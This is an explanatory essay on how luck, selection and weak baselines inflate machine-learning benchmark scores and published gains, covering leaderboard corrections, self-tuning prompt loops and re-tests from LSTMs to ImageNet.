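Suppose 20 teams each build a method that would get 80% of cases right in the long run. They test their methods on the same 1,000 examples. Those examples are only a sample of the cases the methods could be used on, so each method's score will usually be a little above or below 80%. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For an accuracy p and N test examples, it is √(p(1 − p)/N), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points.

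Assume for now that the methods' errors are independent, so that one team's luck has no bearing on another's. Each error, divided by the standard error, then behaves much like a random draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winning method is the one with the largest draw. For n equally good methods, therefore:

expected excess of the best score = standard error × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

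The expected maximum has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates numerical values, including 1.87 for 20 draws. Multiplying this by the standard error of 1.26 points gives an excess of about 2.4 points. The leaderboard would show a best score of about 82.4%, although no method on it has a true accuracy above 80%. If the winning team tested the same method on 1,000 new examples, it should expect to score 80%.

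In practice the errors aren't independent, because the teams share a test set and often use similar methods. An unusually hard set of examples lowers everybody's score. If every pair of methods has errors with the same correlation r, each error is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

error = √r × shared draw + √(1 − r) × own draw

*Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) uses this way of writing equally correlated normal variables. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which method wins, and its average is zero. On average, the winner's excess therefore comes only from the methods' own parts, which is why the formula needs an extra factor of √(1 − r). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to get results for correlated variables from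 those for independent ones.

A correlation of 0.75 halves the excess, because the square root of 1 − 0.75 is 0.5. If two methods each had 80% accuracy, exactly one would be right on 32% of the examples if they were independent, but on only 8% with a correlation of 0.75. The table shows the excess for a test set of 1,000 examples and a true accuracy of 80%.

| Equally good methods | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Excess with independent errors | Excess with r = 0.75 |
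|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of methods. Going from 20 methods to 200 increases it by less than 50%. The size of the test set matters more, because quadrupling the number of examples would halve every figure in the last two columns.

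Assuming that all the methods are equally good gives the largest possible excess. If one method is far ahead, it will win with or without luck, and its score will be about right on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, who called the effect the "optimizer's curse", simulated choices between alternatives whose true values differed by varying amounts. Their results, corrected in 2007 for an error in the simulation, show that the overstatement shrinks as the true values move apart.

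Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, give an example with two models and 500 tasks. When the models' true accuracies were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was about 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true accuracies were 50% and 60%, the winner's score was less than 0.01 points too high on average. Records are therefore least reliable when several groups are nearly tied for the lead, which is also when people argue most about who is ahead.

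It can still make sense to choose the method with the highest score, since it is the best guess if nothing else is known, but it is a mistake to expect the same score again. Economists have the same problem when they choose the policy that did best in a randomised trial and then report its measured effect. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) point out that the usual confidence intervals are also unreliable, and develop intervals that account for how the policy was chosen.

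### Why published gains are too large

Luck can also inflate published gains when each paper compares only two methods. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its baseline. The measured difference will still be positive about half the time. If authors publish only when it is positive, readers see the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, and the average published gain is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard errors of the difference.

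If two methods have the same true accuracy, and one is right and the other wrong on 8% of 1,000 test examples, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 0.89 percentage points. If researchers publish only the comparisons that show a gain, the average published gain would be about 0.7 points. Every researcher could have run the experiment correctly and reported it accurately. The bias comes from leaving out the other comparisons, so a reader can't detect it by checking any one paper.

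The filter can even make harmful changes look good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) works out the case of a change that is really worse by one standard error. The change still measures as better about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement is too favourable by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the change looks like an improvement of about half a standard error. By the same formula, a change that is really better by two standard errors passes nearly every time, and its benefit is overstated by only about 0.06 standard errors on average.

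The share of published progress due to this filter therefore depends on how many new ideas work, which nobody knows. The filter hardly matters if most of them bring large gains, but if most do nothing, it can produce a steady supply of small improvements that look convincing. Publishing the failed comparisons would remove the bias, so conferences have a statistical reason to welcome negative results.

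### Estimating the luck on real leaderboards

On a real leaderboard, nobody knows the models' true accuracies or how closely their errors are correlated. Xu and his colleagues use the leaderboard's results to estimate how much too high the best score is. Their method requires each model's result on each task, which many benchmarks release.

They draw a random sample of tasks from the benchmark, putting each task back after drawing it, so some may appear more than once. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, they draw 268. They rank all the models again using only this sample and record how much higher the new winner scores on the sample than on the full benchmark. They repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences. Because a smaller sample is noisier than the full benchmark, they multiply the average by the square root of 268/500. This gives their estimate of how much luck adds to the top score,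 which they subtract from that score. They do the same for second place, third place and so on.

Drawing whole tasks, with every model's result attached, preserves the correlations between models. Each sample contains fewer tasks than the benchmark because even equally good models usually score slightly differently by chance. With full-sized samples, resampling would reproduce this gap as if it were real, and the apparent leader would come first in too many of the draws. In a smaller sample, the extra noise outweighs such gaps.

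The proof that the method works relies on strong assumptions. The tasks must be independent draws from a single source, and the set of models must be fixed. Models must also fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. Xu and colleagues describe the last condition as an idealisation, since real models are rarely exactly equal.

They therefore also tested the method without relying on the proof. They split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than they would be on a full leaderboard because each half has fewer tasks.

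In a simulation with known true accuracies, based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average overstatement of the winning score from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the typical error of an individual winning score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction can't account for how much luck affected each particular score.

SWE-bench Verified tests AI systems on fixing 500 real software problems. In a snapshot from February 2026 it had 173 entries, each a language model combined with software that lets it work on code. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. This 0.9-point adjustment is the average of the adjustments for the two tied places, and the adjustment for first place alone would be 1.12 points.

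If the top 13 entries were equally good and had independent errors, the simple formula would predict an excess of about 3 points. The estimate is lower because the entries tend to solve the same problems and aren't all equally good.

The order of the entries is also uncertain. In the same draws, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues take the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of its results. They go down the leaderboard and put entries in the same tier as long as their ranges have at least one rank in common, which places 13 entries in the top tier.

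The table shows some of the other benchmarks. Tau2 tests AI agents on customer service, LiveBench tests several general abilities, and WildBench uses requests from real users.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
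| Tau2, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The adjustments for the 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and half were larger than one point. Only two benchmarks had just one model in the top tier. The two largest adjustments were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks, as the formula implies. The telecom benchmark also has few tasks, but its leading model was far enough ahead that luck made little difference.

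The score adjustment for SWE-bench Verified seems fairly robust, but the size of the top tier doesn't. The 500 problems probably aren't independent, because they come from only 12 software projects and a system that understands one project's code may do well on all its problems. When Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the first-place adjustment rose only from 1.12 points to 1.16, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. Using a 95% range of ranks instead of 80% enlarges it to 24. We can safely conclude that any of several entries might be the best.

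Sample size also affects the result. Xu and colleagues chose theirs before looking at the outcomes, and on every benchmark it gave the smallest first-place adjustment of the six sizes they tried. For SWE-bench Verified, the smallest samples would have given an adjustment of 1.91 points. That larger figure isn't necessarily better, because their simulations suggest that small samples overcorrect when one model is clearly ahead.

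The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new state of the art only when their lead is larger than the inflation.

This doesn't show that seven of the records were false. Each old record was inflated too, so subtracting it from the new one cancels much of the inflation. The 0.9-point figure also comes from a later leaderboard with different entries. A better test of a particular record would compare the new and old leaders task by task. Even if most single gains are too small to trust, a year of them can add up to much more than luck could produce.

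Benchmark makers can reduce the inflation of the top score by adding tasks, but somebody has to find, check and maintain each one. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the expected inflation down to half a point, and about 63,000 to bring it down to a tenth of a point. Publishing tiers next to the ranks takes almost no work, but companies may be less eager to announce a first place they share with 12 others.

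### When an AI system selects its own improvements

Researchers increasingly automate the tuning. A program writes several versions of the instructions for a language model, scores each one on a set of test questions and keeps the best. That version's score is inflated for the same reason as the top score on a leaderboard.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things such a score could mean. It could measure how well the chosen instructions did on the questions used to choose them, or it could predict how well someone would do by running the same search again and using the resulting instructions on new questions. Reports often give the first kind of score, although users usually want the prediction.

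One way to estimate future performance is to stop the search, keep a shortlist of candidates, and split a fresh pool of questions into two parts many times. In each split, one part is used to set each candidate's weight, and the other to measure how well the weighted mix performs. In experiments with eleven openly available models, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuned instructions were better than the default ones.

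In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. The result is therefore close to the average performance of the whole shortlist, whereas most people would use the candidate with the highest score. The method allows weights that favor high scorers more strongly, but the proof doesn't directly cover always choosing the single best candidate.

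Hu and Tang studied selection repeated over many rounds. In most of their experiments, a language model rewrote its own instructions. In each round, the model was given some of its failures and generated four new versions. A program scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that were not used for selection.

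The researchers wrote down their design and hypotheses before running the main study, which tested small Qwen models on three tasks: classifying questions by topic (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). With only 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the 600 held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

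A gap of that size is unsurprising with 16 questions, because the standard error of a single score can be as large as 12.5 points. The proposals were also mostly bad. In exploratory runs, the first rewrite often improved on a crude one-sentence instruction, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the version they would replace. When most changes do harm, many that seem to help do so only by chance.

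Hu and Tang found similar overstatement with a newer model that started from competent instructions, and with GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions. The table shows their results with 16 selection questions.

| System and starting point | Task | Gain on the selection questions | Gain on the held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rewriting competent instructions | TREC | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
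| Model rewriting competent instructions | Banking77 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
| GEPA, simple start | TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| GEPA, simple start | Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GEPA, started from its own best result | TREC | 25.0 points | 1.6 points |
| GEPA, started from its own best result | Banking77 | 25.0 points | 4.1 points |

GEPA made a real improvement of 19 points on one task, so these systems can work. Its published results also come from separate test sets, so this finding doesn't call them into question. But reading the program's own log as a record of progress is misleading, especially late in the process, when the easy gains are gone but new ones still appear in the log.

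Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for when the program should accept a change, such as requiring the change to pass a significance test or beat the current version on a second set of questions. None reliably improved the final result. On TREC, the significance test rejected so many useful changes that the two models ended 7 and 12 points lower than with the simple rule.

One possible reason is that when a version wins through luck, its inflated score already makes it harder to replace, because later candidates must beat that score on the same questions. The program may also get stuck with a version that isn't very good. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in", but they didn't isolate it as the cause.

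Correcting the reported gain was easier than improving the selection. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions the program had never used for selection removed the average bias, and it took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as large as many of the gains people hope to measure. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

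The experiments covered only written instructions and fairly small models, and did not include software projects or long tasks for agents. Developers of large systems can use more than 16 questions for a simple task. But they may be limited to a small set when each task takes hours to run, or when they rely on a public benchmark such as Tau2's airline test, which has only 50 tasks.

### What resampling can't correct

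The resampling method corrects for luck in which tasks ended up on the benchmark, but not for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the answers during training. A memorised question counts as a correct answer in every sample that includes it, so memorisation still raises the corrected score. Keeping the questions private reduces contamination but not the winner's curse.

The correction also cannot detect tuning on the test set. If a team tries 100 settings on the test questions and submits only the best, the table of results has one column for that team instead of 100, so the correction treats the team as if it had tried one setting. A company that privately tests several versions of a model and publishes one benefits in the same way. Correcting for this would require the unreported results, or at least an honest count of them.

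More tasks also won't help if the score measures the wrong thing. On WildBench, the correction changes the top score by only 0.1 points. But another language model grades the answers, so the score could be precise and still reflect the grading model's biases.

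## What happened when published gains were tested again

To learn whether an older method lost because it was worse or because it was poorly tuned, researchers have to rerun the comparison and tune each method with equal care. Resampling a leaderboard can't show this. Researchers have rerun such comparisons in several areas of machine learning since 2017, and the published gains have usually shrunk. Sometimes the newer method did worse than the older one. Published gains have held up much better when researchers tested finished models on new data.

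### An old design, properly tuned

In 2017 the LSTM, a neural network with a memory, introduced in 1997, looked outdated as a language model. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared it with the recurrent highway network and NAS, two newer designs that had outperformed it in published results. NAS came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. The comparison used three collections of text, and the same automatic tuner chose the settings for every design.

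The retest measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. It compared networks of about 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a standard collection of text called Penn Treebank. With equal tuning, the best result fell from 69.0 to 58.3 for an LSTM, from 65.4 to 62.2 for a highway network and from 64.0 to 59.7 for NAS, which moved the LSTM from last place to first. Another team working at the same time got an LSTM down to 57.3.

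Results on the second collection, Wikitext-2, show how a false gain can arise. Researchers had been reusing settings that worked on Penn Treebank. Melis and colleagues tested the LSTM on Wikitext-2 with those settings and with settings tuned for Wikitext-2, and got these results for networks of 24 million parameters.

| Design | Settings | Perplexity on Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | reused from Penn Treebank | 76.3 |
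| Highway network | tuned on Wikitext-2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | tuned on Wikitext-2 | 69.8 |
| LSTM | tuned on Wikitext-2 | 65.9 |

If the inventors of NAS had tuned it on Wikitext-2 and compared it with the LSTM in the top row, they would have accurately reported a gain of 6.5 points. If they had tuned the LSTM too, they would have found a loss of 3.9 points. The tuned settings include the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network's numbers, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that it can't simply memorise. For the LSTM, better settings improved the result by 10.4 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs.

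This can happen without cheating, because inventors run and tune a new design many times during development, while the baseline often keeps settings from an older paper. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained so little from their tuning because its inventors had already tuned it. They concede that their set-up may somehow have favoured the LSTM. On the third collection, the LSTM and the highway network performed about equally well, and neither matched the best published highway network, which had trained for about ten times as long.

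### Budgets, luck and forgotten baselines

Melis and colleagues needed thousands of training runs, which few laboratories could afford. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network, a type of image generator that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. They tried 100 random settings for each version on each of four sets of pictures, then retrained each winner 50 times to see how much its score varied. They found that a poor version with a large tuning budget could beat a good one with a small budget.

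The scores measured how far the generated pictures differed from real ones, so lower was again better. One newer version scored worst of the seven on handwritten digits (20.3, against 6.8 for a version from the 2014 paper) but best on celebrity faces (30.0 against 55.0). Lucic and colleagues concluded that nothing consistently beat the 2014 version. Their results for another newer version, the Wasserstein GAN, were slightly better than this conclusion suggests. It had a better average than the 2014 version on each of the four datasets, though by only 0.1 on the digits. They also used only one network architecture, and larger pictures might have shown bigger differences between the versions.

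Luck in training can also look like progress. Training usually involves random choices, which depend on a starting number called a seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues, including Joelle Pineau, who later started the reproducibility challenge, tested four popular reinforcement learning algorithms on tasks such as making a simulated animal run. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results looked like those of two different algorithms. None of the papers they reviewed, including their own, had used more than five seeds. Results also varied with the software used, so two teams could get different results from nominally the same baseline.

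Sometimes researchers leave out the strongest baseline because it is old and simple. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) examined neural networks that recommend products or films, published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers liked, could beat 11 of the 12 networks whose results were reproducible. None of the 12 was consistently better than older methods that also learn from data. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Kevin Musgrave and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that years of reported advances in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together, had brought little improvement under fair conditions.

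### When the rival comes from another field

The largest count of weak baselines comes from physics. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how air, water or plasma moves, and have spent decades writing programs that solve them. Many researchers now train neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard solver on a fluid problem. They found 82, of which 76 reported that the network was faster.

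Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one of two rules. The rules required a paper to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and to use an efficient solver.

The equal-accuracy rule matters because anyone can make a standard solver faster by making it less accurate. A typical paper compared the speed of a network with that of the more accurate solver that had produced its training data. In the most cited paper, the solver divided the fluid into a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the network was about 1,000 times faster. McGreivy and Hakim found that a different solver on a grid of 7 by 7 cells was a fairer match, and the network was only seven times faster than that one. They redid the comparisons in ten papers this way, and in seven of them the stronger baseline beat the network. In one of those seven, a network reported as 24 times faster turned out to be ten times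 slower.

McGreivy and Hakim decided which solvers counted as efficient, and another specialist might disagree about some. But they are experts in this area, they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and a factor of 240 is large enough to allow for considerable disagreement. The ten papers they retested aren't a random sample, because they mostly chose well-known papers on simple problems.

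They also checked whether researchers leave out unfavorable comparisons. Another popular kind of network is known to be much slower than standard solvers on these problems. In a random sample of 60 papers about it, only 7 mentioned its speed relative to standard solvers, 5 of them in the abstract. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that reported outperforming standard solvers did so in the abstract.

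McGreivy and Hakim blame both the rewards for positive results and a lack of expertise. Even specialists can find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest, and they study solvers' mathematical properties more than they run benchmarks. Among other remedies, McGreivy and Hakim propose that physicists make more use of the common task method by setting challenge problems with an agreed measure of success, as biologists did for predicting the shapes of proteins.

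### Transformers, with the settings held fixed

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, but the models people use contain few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 of these changes in the same software, using models of about 223 million parameters, on translation, summarising and answering questions. Most made no meaningful difference. Of those that helped, most were small, made the model bigger or slower, or had been invented in the same software. To rule out mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied approved them.

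Unlike Melis and colleagues, this team kept the settings nearly the same for every variant, arguing that a useful improvement shouldn't depend on delicate tuning. It also tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, and the best still did worse than the standard transformer. But researchers had developed the settings on standard transformers, so holding them fixed probably favors the standard transformer. A re-test can therefore make a new method look weaker than it is.

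Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 changes, most of them newer, on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times from different seeds, and its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 48.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. After correcting for the number of changes tested, they found only two that were significantly better than the baseline, by 0.9 and 0.7 points, and five that were significantly worse. When they tried one of the two better changes on a model with 3 billion parameters, training failed in all three attempts.

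Their title may be too pessimistic, though. At the larger size, they also completed runs for seven changes that had looked at least slightly promising, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They compared all seven with a single baseline run, so bad luck in that run would have made every change look better than it was. But if luck matters about as much at this size as at the smaller one, only very bad luck could explain gaps that large, so several of the changes probably do help a little.

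Published papers had recommended many changes, and a few of those that Narang and colleagues found useful have also lasted. Two of them, a simpler way of rescaling signals inside the network and a replacement for one of its basic functions, are part of the standard model that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline.

### How AdamW came to look slow

Developers also spend heavily on pretraining, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. The algorithm that adjusts the model's numbers during training, called the optimizer, is usually AdamW. Many papers have claimed a faster optimizer, often one twice as fast, but few developers have switched. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested AdamW and ten others to find out why in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025).

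They measured speed by how much text a model needs to reach a given loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text:

speedup = text AdamW needs to reach that loss / text the new optimizer needs to reach it

Several of the earlier papers had used AdamW with the recipe published for GPT-3, including its learning rate. Wen and colleagues trained a model of about 100 million parameters with that recipe and made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. By the formula, a new optimizer that only matches well-tuned AdamW would therefore get a speedup of up to 2 over the GPT-3 recipe, and one that is 10% faster than well-tuned AdamW would get up to 2.2.

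*The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports a nearly twofold speedup from giving different parts of the network different learning rates. Wen and colleagues list it among the papers that used the GPT-3 recipe. They didn't re-test the method, so it may still have some real advantage.

To compare the optimizers fairly, the researchers tuned each one by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that clearly helped, and stopping when nothing did. They repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of text. The best settings differed a great deal between optimizers. Weight decay, which keeps the model's numbers small, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, so using the same value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

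The best optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where they also brought no improvement on ordinary benchmarks. The paper on Soap came closest to the measured result of all the original papers. It had reported a speed 1.4 times that of AdamW and was one of the few to tune AdamW separately.

In a similar study released at about the same time, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models and also found that several optimizers beat a tuned AdamW. Their best performers were AdEMAMix and MARS, but Wen and colleagues found that MARS lost to Muon and Soap. Wen and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that the other team processed much less text at each training step, which suits different optimizers. They also tuned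 some settings more thoroughly. Although these two careful teams disagreed about which optimizer is best, both found that AdamW is harder to beat than papers proposing rival optimizers had reported.

Equal tuning is also difficult to define. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should include. Testing five values of just one setting from each group, in every combination, would take nearly two million runs, so researchers have to choose a small fraction to try.

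### Re-tests of interpretability tools

Researchers who study the inside of language models have had the same trouble. Many use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, in the hope that each stands for something a person can recognise. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether these features make it easier to detect what a model is representing. Earlier work had reported an advantage, and some of the paper's own early results showed one too, but both disappeared against stronger baselines.

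Sparse autoencoders did better in a later test of a different use, steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by turning features up or down. A 2025 comparison had found them far worse at steering than simpler methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that the features were poorly labelled, so people often turned up the wrong ones. With a new labelling method, sparse autoencoders did about as well as one of that comparison's baselines, a standard way of retraining a small part of a model.

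In 2025 and 2026, as in earlier years, published gains shrank when they were re-tested under fairer conditions. But the recent re-tests seldom found a whole line of work worthless. Several optimizers and transformer changes did help, though by less than originally reported, and sparse autoencoders did well in one use after failing in another. Re-testers also probably choose claims they already doubt, so we can't estimate from these studies what share of all published gains would survive.

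### New pictures for old models

Another kind of re-test keeps the models and changes the data. Researchers had been scoring models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures for almost ten years, long enough that they could have tuned their methods to quirks of those pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them in the same way. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from the Tiny Images collection, which was still available.

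Every model was less accurate on the new test images than on the original ones. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most widely used models, equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking by accuracy hardly changed.

| Model | Original ImageNet pictures | New pictures | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, winner in 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
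| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| PNASNet, best on the original pictures | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

(These are lower than the contest scores because a model had only one guess.)

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

drop = overfitting to the old test set + greater difficulty of the new pictures + luck in drawing them

Luck can't explain why models scored lower on the new pictures, because with 10,000 pictures it would rarely move a score by more than a point. Later models dropped less than earlier ones. Overfitting should have had the opposite effect, since researchers had by then had years to tune their methods to the old pictures. A model that scored one point higher than another on the old ImageNet pictures typically scored about 1.1 points higher on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the difference was about 1.7 points.

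The remaining explanation is that the new pictures were harder. The team could recover nearly the original scores by using only the easiest of the new pictures, so small differences in how people select pictures can move a score by ten points or more. An accuracy of 83% on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will be right elsewhere, even on pictures from the same website. ImageNet scores are still a good guide to which of two models is better, unless the scores are very close. For example, the model in fourth place on the original pictures, only 0.4 points behind the leader, came first on the new ones.

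The argument about later models is indirect because Recht and colleagues couldn't be sure how much harder the new pictures were. They would have preferred a second test set chosen at random and set aside years before. Kaggle contests have such a set, so a study of more than a hundred of them, led by Rebecca Roelofs, is a cleaner test. It also found little sign of substantial overfitting, even though contestants were competing for prize money and a place in a public ranking.

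### A deliberately different ImageNet

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether ImageNet itself had pushed the field towards particular methods. They built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it, apart from having the same size and number of categories. A faithful copy wouldn't have worked, because if ImageNet's many dog breeds and tidy photographs had given certain designs an advantage, the copy would have given them the same advantage. When they trained the main designs from ImageNet's history from scratch on the new dataset, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

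This is the best evidence against a strong version of the dataset critics' argument, that different networks would have performed best on a different ImageNet. The choice of categories and the way people checked the pictures matter a great deal to anyone who appears in them, but they don't seem to have determined which of these networks did best.

However, the result doesn't test the omission claim. The test covered only designs that researchers had developed on ImageNet and kept because they did well there, so it doesn't show how ideas dropped after poor ImageNet scores would have done. Like ImageNet, ImageNot also has a very large number of labelled pictures, which Dotan and Milli thought had favoured deep learning. A small ImageNot might have produced a different ranking, much as the ranking of two older methods in Li's slides reversed when the number of categories grew.

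Scores again held up less well than rankings when models were tested on new data. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet by searching the captions in LAION's huge collection of web images, and models trained on the original did significantly worse on the new version. They trace this to the way ImageNet's workers looked at each picture when selecting it, which favours stereotypical examples. Selecting by caption alone lets in ordinary photographs with odd angles and cluttered rooms.

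### Why constant reuse did less harm than expected

Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems observes in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine-learning researchers have always experimented freely, without any apparent rules, and that the benchmark is the only check on them. According to the textbook, rankings should not be this reliable when researchers use the same test set so heavily, and why they are remains partly a puzzle.

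Part of Hardt's answer is that a benchmark only has to rank models correctly, which is easier than scoring them accurately. Unusually easy test pictures, for example, raise everybody's score together. Another part is that researchers build on the current leader and mostly ignore whatever falls short of it. This is a little like a rule that Avrim Blum and Hardt studied in 2015. They showed that a test set lasts much longer if a leaderboard gives out new information only when somebody clearly beats the record.

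A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose researchers score 10,000 methods on 50,000 test examples. If they fixed all the methods in advance, there would be a 95% chance that every score was within about 1.1 points of the method's true accuracy. If they instead choose each new method after seeing whether the earlier ones passed some mark, there are as many possible sequences of results as ways to answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The guarantee has to cover every method they might have tried in any of those sequences, so the margin grows to about 26 points, which is too wide to be useful. If they react only to new records, and there are at most 20, far fewer sequences are possible and the margin is about 3.9 points.

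(For M methods that might have been tried and n examples, the margin is √(ln(40M)/2n), from a standard inequality about averages. M is 10,000 in the first case, about 2 to the power of 10,000 in the second, and about 10 to the power of 64 in the third.)

These are worst-case limits, and real errors are usually much smaller. In practice, researchers also see exact scores, including many from their own tuning that never become records. So the calculation shows only that caring about nothing but the record, a habit critics have good reason to dislike, could also protect the test set. It doesn't prove that this habit protected ImageNet.

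### How both results can be true

Rankings hold up well on new data even though many published gains disappear under equal tuning, because a new test set can't show that a baseline was poorly tuned. The LSTM with the borrowed settings would presumably do just as badly on new Wikipedia pages, and NAS would beat it again. The ranking would be reproducible but still wrong about which design is better, because it compares trained models and nobody had tuned the LSTM properly.

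Recht and colleagues showed that the models with the best scores really were the best models, but not why they were better. When researchers credit a gain to a new idea, they are usually making a claim about why. A company that only wants the best available model can mostly trust the ranking, but a researcher deciding which idea to build on also needs the baselines to be fair.

Large gains are also more likely to hold up. In 2012 AlexNet, trained with extra pictures, beat its closest rival by almost 11 percentage points, far more than tuning or luck could explain. The rival teams had also tuned their own entries for the same contest. Many of the claims that failed re-tests were about much smaller differences, and the inventor of the new method had usually run both sides of the comparison. The fluid-simulation papers are the exception. They reported enormous gains, which disappeared in re-tests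 because the papers had compared the speed of methods with different accuracy.

The culture of ranking has been fairly good at picking out large advances that many people then used and tuned, but much less good at telling small advances from none. This is a problem because reviewers often ask for small advances.

### Where language models break the pattern

ImageNet entrants mostly trained on the same pictures, and almost all of them kept the test pictures out of training. Language-model developers choose their own training text, often a large part of the public web, which also contains benchmark questions and answers. This contamination affects some models more than others, so it can change their ranking as well as their scores.

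In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems to match those in the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time hardly dropped at all. This result is less reassuring than Recht's, in which all the models fell by similar amounts on a new ImageNet test set.

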